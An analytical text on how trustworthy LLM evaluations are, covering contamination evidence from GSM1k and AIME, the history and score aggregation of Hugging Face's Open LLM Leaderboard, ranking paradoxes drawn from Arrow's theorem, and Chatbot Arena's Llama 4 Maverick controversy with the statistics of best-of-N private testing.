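Zhang and colleagues went further than Recht and colleagues in checking that the new test was no harder. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, the people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. They also gave 14 people 15 minutes for each test, and these people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. That is only about 60 solved problems per test, too few to detect a difference in difficulty of a few points. Two models trained on data older than GSM8K showed little difference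 between their scores on the two tests, but at least one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either test.

They tested 63 models. The table shows results for a selection of them, including results from a second prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
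| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, showed little or no drop.

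Individual drops are less certain than the overall pattern. For a model that scores around 75%, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a three-point drop could be due to chance. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points with the standard prompt but only 2.3 with the second. DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and slightly higher on GSM1k. With the second prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. Trouble with the answer format under the standard prompt had presumably hidden the gap.

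Models with similar GSM8K scores often had different drops on GSM1k, whereas models with similar scores on the old ImageNet test had similar drops on the new one. Math-Shepherd, a math model built on Mistral 7B, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7.0 points on GSM1k. A slightly harder test could lower both scores, but it is unlikely to cause so large a reversal by itself. GSM8K scores therefore put some models in the wrong order, which the old ImageNet scores largely did not.

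Even so, these models kept most of their performance on new problems. Math-Shepherd kept about nine tenths of its score on problems it could not have seen. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, not far behind Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. A score inflated by several points is unfair to competitors whose scores did not benefit in the same way, but it does not mean that the model only recites answers.

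GSM1k also helps to interpret the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K, which disappeared after equal fine-tuning. The largest drop on GSM1k's new problems was 8 points, and most were much smaller. The two experiments used different models, so we cannot simply subtract one figure from the other. But the results suggest that much of the lead would have remained on new questions, and so came from practice or ability rather than memorised questions.

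### Signs of memorized questions

A model may score lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K because it memorized the old ones, but scores alone can't distinguish this from other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists some of them: the two tests may be imperfectly matched, the new one may be harder in some unmeasured way, or the model may have adapted to the style of GSM8K's questions.

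Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for more direct evidence of memory. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they saw during training. For each model whose probabilities they could obtain, they calculated

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where c is the number of characters in a GSM8K test example and p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A higher result means that the model finds the text easier to predict.

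Models that predicted GSM8K's text better tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The abstract labels the same figure as a squared correlation, which would imply a stronger relationship. The pattern is consistent with some memorization, but a model could also predict GSM8K well because it had been trained on many similar problems.

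Several exceptions suggest that memorisation does not fully explain the drops in score. Of all the models, two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and highest predictability for the test text, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it predicted the test text relatively poorly. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

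Zhang and colleagues suggest two other causes: training on similar data and choosing the final checkpoint by its GSM8K score. The second would make GSM8K a selection target. Removing every copy of the test from the training data would not prevent either.

The absence of a drop is ambiguous too. Leading developers' models may have shown no drop because the developers removed test questions more carefully, or because the models were able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have taken special care with that model alone. If they are right, a model can be contaminated and still show no drop.

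Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by causing the contamination themselves. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), a paper on removing the effects of contamination, describes an experiment that separates the effects of practice and memory. Each model first trains on 660 problems from GSM8K's official training set to become familiar with the task. A copy then trains further on data that include 660 of the 1,319 test questions but not the other 659. If the copy improves more on the leaked questions than on the others, and the two halves are equally hard, memory is the likely reason. This method works only on models that researchers train themselves.

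### Fresh tests in 2025 and 2026

By June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to compare them. Much of the later work on fresh questions uses AIME, an American mathematics competition, because it publishes new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on competitions and found that many scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute this gap to contamination.

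The drop in scores on the 2025 AIME fits contamination, but it would also appear if that exam was somewhat harder. Zhang and colleagues matched GSM1k to GSM8K for difficulty, but nobody did this for the two AIME exams. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point difference is three problems. Testing 50 models doesn't make up for the small number of problems, because every model faces the same ones.

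*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes the 2025 exam as more challenging. It also reports that scores dropped markedly between the two exams for models trained by reinforcement learning, while models trained to imitate worked solutions held up better. A harder exam should affect both groups, so this comparison is better evidence of overfitting than the drop alone. But it concerns new problems of a familiar kind. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that gains in mathematics carried over to other abilities better with reinforcement learning.

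The cause of a drop in scores on newer problems can be hard to identify. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The results differed mainly in how often the model finished its reasoning, which was 62.0% of the time on the older problems and 36.7% on the new ones. Whenever it finished a 2025 problem, its answer was right. The paper attributes the drop to the new problems being harder or less familiar, not to the model having relied on memorised answers. But a model may also finish a problem sooner if it has partly memorised it, so the difference in completion rates does not rule out memorisation.

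New problems can also resemble older ones. The *MathArena* team searched online for the AIME 2025 problems and found that eight already existed in a similar form. Most were among the easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

GSM8K still appears to be contaminated for small models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on executable reasoning, applied a statistical test for memorised text to four models with roughly two to four billion parameters. The test flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model. When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators and changed the solutions to match, it flagged none. They conclude that the models had memorised the original text. But the new definitions also make the solutions unlike ordinary arithmetic, which could affect the test for reasons other than memorisation. The test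 also didn't measure accuracy, so the percentages don't show how much memorisation raised the models' scores.

Models can still benefit from practice on similar problems when every test question is new. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluates forecasting models, which predict how a series of measurements will continue. All of the models came out before 2026, and the test uses only measurements from 2026, so none of them could have memorized the answers. The paper argues that familiarity from pretraining still affects the results. The same applies to AIME, where each year's new problems require much the same techniques as the old ones.

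None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, but a high score on a fresh test limits how far a model's score can have dropped from older tests. For example, if the 2026 AIME problems were new to Gemma 4 31B, its score of 89.2% can be at most 10.8 points below its score on older exams.

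## How the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025, ranked thousands of open models. Like most public rankings, it combined several benchmarks, so a model's place depended on what each benchmark measured and how Hugging Face combined the scores.

### The first version

The leaderboard began as an internal project at Hugging Face, where a team wanted to compare several published models but could not reproduce their scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), developers published scores without the code behind them, and most chose prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance. The team therefore ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with the same software.

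Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Benchmarks 201* that her colleagues chose benchmarks that appeared in all the big papers of the time, such as MMLU and ARC. The team later added GSM8K. It also tried the reading test DROP but removed it because the software treated a period as the end of an answer and so cut decimal numbers short. By 2024 the ranking used the plain average of six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The team had picked most of these tests because developers already reported them, which is not evidence that together they measured general capability well.

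The ranking soon affected fundraising as well as research. Start-ups wrote to thank the maintainers because a high rank had helped them raise money. By June 2024 the team had evaluated about 7,400 models, most of which users had submitted, and the site had drawn more than 2 million visitors in ten months.

Hugging Face evaluated models for free on spare computing capacity, so cost influenced its choice of tests. A model with 70 billion parameters took about 20 hours to evaluate on hardware that rents for roughly $100 an hour. The team used many multiple-choice questions partly because they are much cheaper to run than questions that require written answers.

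Giving every model the same prompt made the scores reproducible but not necessarily fair. Fourrier's team tried several ways of presenting MMLU questions, such as leaving out the list of choices or putting the answer letters in parentheses, and scores varied by as much as 30 points. A model trained on the leaderboard's format could therefore have a large advantage.

### Contaminated and merged models

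Hugging Face reported that some newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because people had included these benchmarks in instruction-tuning datasets. Its definition of contamination covered training on very similar data as well as on the test questions, so some of these models may have trained only on similar data. A Hugging Face maintainer told users that the team had paused discussions about contamination while it built an evaluation tool, but had flagged some merged models.

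Merging combines the weights of existing models into a new one, usually without further training. Some of the top-ranked models came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Hugging Face described them as fascinating and impressive, but observed that people mostly used new models from large developers.

Merging models takes little computation, so one person can make many merged models and submit them all. If 100 merged models are equally capable and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of half a point to each one's average score, the highest score will be about 1.25 points too high on average. A merged model can also inherit memorized answers from the models it combines.

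### The replacement of 2024

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks. Models had reached human scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, contamination had distorted some results, and the tests contained errors. For example, the software treated a colon as the end of a GSM8K answer, so several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero. A model that should have scored 60% on GSM8K would lose 10 points from its six-benchmark average.

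The new set consisted of MMLU Pro, GPQA, BBH, the hardest problems from MATH, and two lesser-known tests, MuSR and IFEval. MuSR contains puzzles of about a thousand words each, such as murder mysteries. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing without capital letters.

Scores fell sharply, which left models room to improve. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B Instruct led with 43.02 out of 100, followed by Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.67. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a 2024 newsletter article. But five of the new top ten, including the top two, kept fairly stable positions.

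The size of the changes in rank does not measure how much models had overfitted to the old benchmarks, because Hugging Face also changed the abilities it tested and the way it combined scores. Latent Space suggests that the models that changed rank had most likely overfitted to those benchmarks or trained on their questions. Some models did score high on GSM8K and almost zero on the hard MATH problems, as one would expect if they had prepared only for GSM8K, but the MATH problems are also far more difficult. The 01.AI models rose on mathematics because the new version no longer cut off their answers.

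### Rescoring and retirement

The new version had its own scoring fault, rejecting some correct MATH answers because of their formatting. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. If 3,751 models were spread evenly over 50 points, a change of less than three points would move a model 200 places.

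Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, nine months after the overhaul, although Fourrier had expected to replace the benchmarks again once they became too easy. By then it had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face. An employee who posts as burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and argued that sharing the work among many community leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company. The post recommended several alternatives, the first of which ranked models by human votes. One user objected that the remaining leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, which left independent developers nowhere to compare theirs.

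Companies' own announcements do not fill that gap. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. The data cover only 2025, so they cannot show whether the leaderboard's retirement made comparison harder.

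### Averaging raw and adjusted scores

The 2024 version of the leaderboard also adjusted scores for guessing before averaging them, as DataComp-LM does. It subtracted the chance score from each score and divided the result by the range between chance and a perfect score. The first version had averaged raw scores.

Subtracting chance takes the same number of points from every model, so it would not change the ranking by itself. The division can change it, because it gives more weight to benchmarks where guessing scores higher. One raw point becomes 2 normalized points on a test with two options per question, 1.33 with four options and 1.11 with ten. On a test with written answers, where guessing earns nothing, it stays at 1.

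Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA after normalization, while the base version scored 19.67. GPQA questions have four options, so the raw scores were about 28.7% and 39.8%, and normalization widened the gap from 11 points to almost 15. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had made the model lose some expert knowledge.

Hugging Face illustrates the change with two imaginary models and two tests. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two answer choices per question. Model B scores 10 and 40.

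| Model | Raw average | Normalized average | Normalized average without a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 5 | −5 |

Normalization puts B ahead only because scores below chance count as zero. Without that rule, the formula would turn B's 40 into −20 and A would keep its lead. The rule is reasonable, since a score below chance usually reflects bad luck or trouble with the answer format.

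Both averages also give more influence to tests on which scores vary widely. If scores range from 10 to 70 on one test and from 40 to 45 on another, the first will largely determine the ranking. The harmonic mean, which BBEH uses, favors models without very low scores but still depends on the size of each score.

### Counting wins instead of points

Some benchmarks use only the order of the models on each test, so they don't have to compare points from different tests. HELM, a suite from Stanford University, ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats other models across all tasks. Average rank gives the same order as win rate when there are no ties, because a model's rank on a task equals the number of models minus the number it beats.

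With either method, adding new models can change the order of existing ones. Suppose A beats B on two of three tasks, and then two more models, C and D, are added to the ranking.

| Task | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

Before C and D join, A has two wins and B has one. After they join, A beats all three other models on each of the first two tasks and none on the third, for six wins. B beats two models on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third, for seven wins. B now leads, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks.

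Under win rate, the order of A and B depends on which other models people enter. One could defend this on the grounds that C and D reveal something about the third task, where two models fit between B and A. But if B's developer can submit models too, it has a reason to build some like C and D. The Open LLM Leaderboard accepted large numbers of submissions, so a ranking by win rate would have been vulnerable to this. It used averages instead, and adding a model never changes another model's average.

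Adding a model can reverse the order of two others in real data too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average rank in accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

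### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates has to violate at least one of a few reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The conditions then become:

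- If every task places A above B, the final ranking does too.
- No single task determines the final ranking regardless of the others.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two models.
- The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

Win rates violate the third condition, as the example with C and D shows. The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, which use more information than the order of the models. But an average depends on how much each task counts, and Zhang and Hardt devised a way to measure this dependence.

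They imagine replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. If a share α of the original key remains, each model's expected score becomes

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × chance.

Randomizing part of a task's answer key keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the differences between their scores, which can change which model has the higher average. Suppose A scores 80 and 50 on two four-option tasks and B scores 60 and 65. A leads on average by 65 to 62.5. If half of the first task's answer key is randomized, A's score on that task falls to 52.5 and B's to 42.5. B then leads on average by 53.75 to 51.25.

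Zhang and Hardt call this an irrelevant change because it leaves the order on every task intact. That label is debatable, since the change also halves the weight of the first task, and how much a task should count is a real question. Their measure is still useful as a test of how strongly a ranking depends on the weights. They searched for the combination of changes that would alter each ranking most, and compared the result with how much the tasks disagreed. Their formula for disagreement, which they call diversity, is

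W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To get Σ, one adds up each model's ranks across all tasks, subtracts the average of these totals from each, squares the differences and sums them. W is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Suite | Diversity (W) | Pairs of models in reversed order | Largest move, as a share of the longest possible |
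|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the suites tested, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model in the top 100 could move about 85 places.

These are worst cases, in which up to about 99% of a task's answer key could be random, leaving the task almost no weight. But a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move about 45 places when at least half of every key had to stay intact, a limit that keeps each task's weight to at least half of any other's. Hugging Face made a change of similar size when it normalized scores, which doubles the weight of a two-option test relative to one with written answers.

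The trade-off between diversity and stability is an empirical finding that Arrow's theorem inspired but does not imply. Part of it follows from simple arithmetic, however. If every task places model A above model B, A leads under any weights, but if the tasks disagree, the leader depends on the weights. The experiments estimate the size of the effect in real suites. All of the suites did roughly as well as, or worse than, a straight line between two artificial extremes, a suite that repeats one task and a suite of random scores.

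Tasks can rank models differently without measuring usefully different things, since random scores produce the most disagreement. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the Open LLM Leaderboard's high diversity came partly from its mix of tasks and partly from unreliable models, because almost anyone could submit one. They also used only the top 100 models, which probably raised the diversity further. Those models have similar averages, so one that is weaker on some task has to be stronger on another, which makes the tasks seem to disagree more than they would across all models.

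Zhang and Hardt also tested 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate. In more than half of them, adding weaker models to the top 20% could move at least one of the top models by half the length of the list or more. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores.

### When a consistent ranking exists

Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's fourth condition is too demanding for benchmarks, because real results follow patterns. They recommend comparing models two at a time and ranking A above B if most voters do. Under this rule, A stays ahead of B in the example above no matter how many models are added. The voters in their experiments are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, rather than tasks.

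However, majority voting across metrics can produce cycles. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beat one of the others on two of the three metrics, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which rules out such circles. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

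- Single-peaked rankings: it is possible to arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one best model, and models rank lower the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric ranks one group entirely above the other.
- Near agreement: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

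Metrics can satisfy the first condition even if a different model comes first on each. On questions about human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, all three rankings have a single peak. Majority rule then ranks the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second, and the newer GPT-4 last.

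Across many combinations of models and metrics on HELM's version of MMLU, ranking models by a majority of the metrics gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and in 80.84% of cases with one measure each of accuracy, speed and answer length.

The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly an answer has to match the official one, so they were bound to give similar results for most models. The trade-off that Zhang and Hardt describe therefore remains, since consistent rankings are most common when the measures being combined are most alike. Most of the sets also contained only three to five models, and larger sets satisfied the conditions less often. Consistent rankings would be much harder to achieve on a leaderboard with thousands of models.

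These conditions guarantee a consistent ranking, but one can exist without them. Of 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection, only 4 met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, though some of those others beat each other in a circle. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues propose reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

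### How researchers use leaderboards

According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, developers trusted the Open LLM Leaderboard to help them decide which models to use. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, and report that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. One researcher called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space."

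Perhaps only a few of the study's eight participants both distrusted leaderboards and used them regularly. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, only three described using one to narrow their choice, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people. Sadeghi and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to researchers in general.

The reasons for distrust were more consistent. Seven participants said that developers can prepare for fixed tests. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, but the interviewers had shown them both kinds of leaderboard, so some were judging something they had only just learned about. Five wanted separate scores for different tasks instead of one combined score, and seven wanted to see what each model costs to use. One participant said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%."

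Some participants felt pressure to use the rankings even if they distrusted them. All three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models. Participants in other fields reported no such pressure.

Fourrier suggested that Latent Space's listeners use leaderboards to find three or four models with suitable abilities, speed and cost, and then try each one on their own task. Some of these researchers already did something similar.

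## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 release

Chatbot Arena lets its visitors decide what to test and how much each test counts, choices that the Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers had to make themselves. Visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities, working under the name LMSYS, launched the site in 2023 and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. In 2024 it ran entirely on donated money and computing credits, according to LMSYS (2024). By 2026 it was a company with more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and a run rate of $100 million a year, according to Arena (2026).

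### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can ask as many further questions as they like, then votes for one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

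A plain win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength ξ. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

Software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The site then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which

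P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This prediction assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If a model is good at programming but poor at Russian, its score will depend on what visitors ask.

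Every score has a confidence interval because it comes from a limited number of votes. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

### Why it looked like a test of general quality

By January 2024, 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena conversations in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues argue that fixed tests leak into training data and miss the open-ended way people use chatbots. Many ordinary requests also have no single correct answer. A steady supply of new prompts from the public seemed to solve these problems, and Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes.

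But voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that controls for answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. This removes some of the effect of style, but it doesn't account for friendliness or flattery, which can also win votes.

The ranking could also differ from what people chose for their work. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked only 20th in April 2025. That month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, which lets companies easily switch between models. Usage is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on price and one large customer can distort it. Still, the people building software on these models apparently wanted something different from what Arena voters rewarded.

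### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave Maverick's Arena score as 1417 but attributed it to "an experimental chat version." That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the Arena.

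The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it promised to update its rules.

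Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the score came from a different model than the one they could download.

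The released version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it, The Decoder reports. It was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

The two versions probably shared most of their training, so the 30-place gap suggests that tuning a model for Arena voters can greatly change its rank. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so its score was a fair measure of their preferences, even though this looks like causal Goodhart. The score was a poor guide to the downloadable model, and it did not show that either version was better at mathematics or programming.

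### Private tests before a release

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's problems went well beyond one release. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The team began the project after noticing that a Cohere model was appearing in few battles. Their data cover about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers.

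The Arena's public records omit battles with unreleased models. To find those models, Singh and colleagues ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, as well as ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their maker. Meta's count may also have been unusually high because the company was preparing to release Llama 4 during this period. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports, without naming Meta, that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place.

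Singh and colleagues allege that an undisclosed policy let a few favored developers test many variants and publish only the best. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMArena adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

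Both sides are partly right, because LMSYS's published policy described anonymous testing of unreleased models but did not mention testing many variants at once. Cohere's tests are weak evidence that developers generally knew about this option, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere submitted its first private variants as part of their study.

The Arena also stresses that it publishes scores only for models the public can use, a rule LMArena repeats in its introduction to the site. Willison objects that this does not answer the main complaint, which is that a developer can look at all the private scores and then release whichever variant did best.

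### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, and luck adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all N are below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The largest error is therefore above zero on average. With 27 standard normal errors, the largest averages about 2.0, so

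expected excess ≈ 2.0 × σ.

If all 27 variants are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of 10 points, publishing only the highest score overstates the model's rating by about 20 points. The model would then appear to win 53% of its battles against an equally strong opponent, instead of 50%.

For a model that meets evenly matched opponents with known scores, the standard error of its score is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, ignoring ties. A standard error of 10 points therefore requires about 1,200 votes per variant.

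| Variants tested | Average of the largest standard normal error | Excess after 1,200 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 points | 14 points |

The excess is smaller if the variants share some of their errors, perhaps because the same visitors tested all of them in the same weeks. A shared error raises or lowers every variant's score by the same amount, so it does not affect which one comes first. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 20-point excess falls to about 14 points.

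Votes cast after the release reduce the excess further, because they weren't used to choose the variant. If the site adds 3,600 new votes to the original 1,200, a quarter of the combined votes come from the private test, and the expected excess falls from 20 points to 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena, also argues that continued voting soon makes the bias negligible. But developers announce their scores on the day of release, before many of those votes have come in.

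Singh and colleagues and the Arena also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants added about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. The Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so the Arena's figure is the more plausible estimate of what luck alone can add.

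Singh and colleagues also submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within normal statistical error. The intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, so two identical models' scores would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who published only the higher score would have moved up four places by luck.

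The Arena's stronger objection, made in its technical note, is that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes luck with real differences between variants. The Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the standard error is still 10 points, but the variants' true Arena strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of 27 will then score about 45 points above the average variant. By the formula for the real share of a lead, four fifths of this, or 36 points, is a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other 9 points are luck.

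Fresh votes will remove the 9 points due to luck but leave the 36 due to voters preferring the variant. Whether those 36 points reflect greater capability depends on why voters prefer it, since it may give more accurate answers or may use more emojis. When variants differ substantially, luck is the smaller problem and the easier one to fix.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. The Arena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

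More battles make a model's score more precise but do not necessarily raise it, because the Arena reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling. Extra battles also give the developer more data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to request data from the Arena, which shares only 20% of that model's battles.

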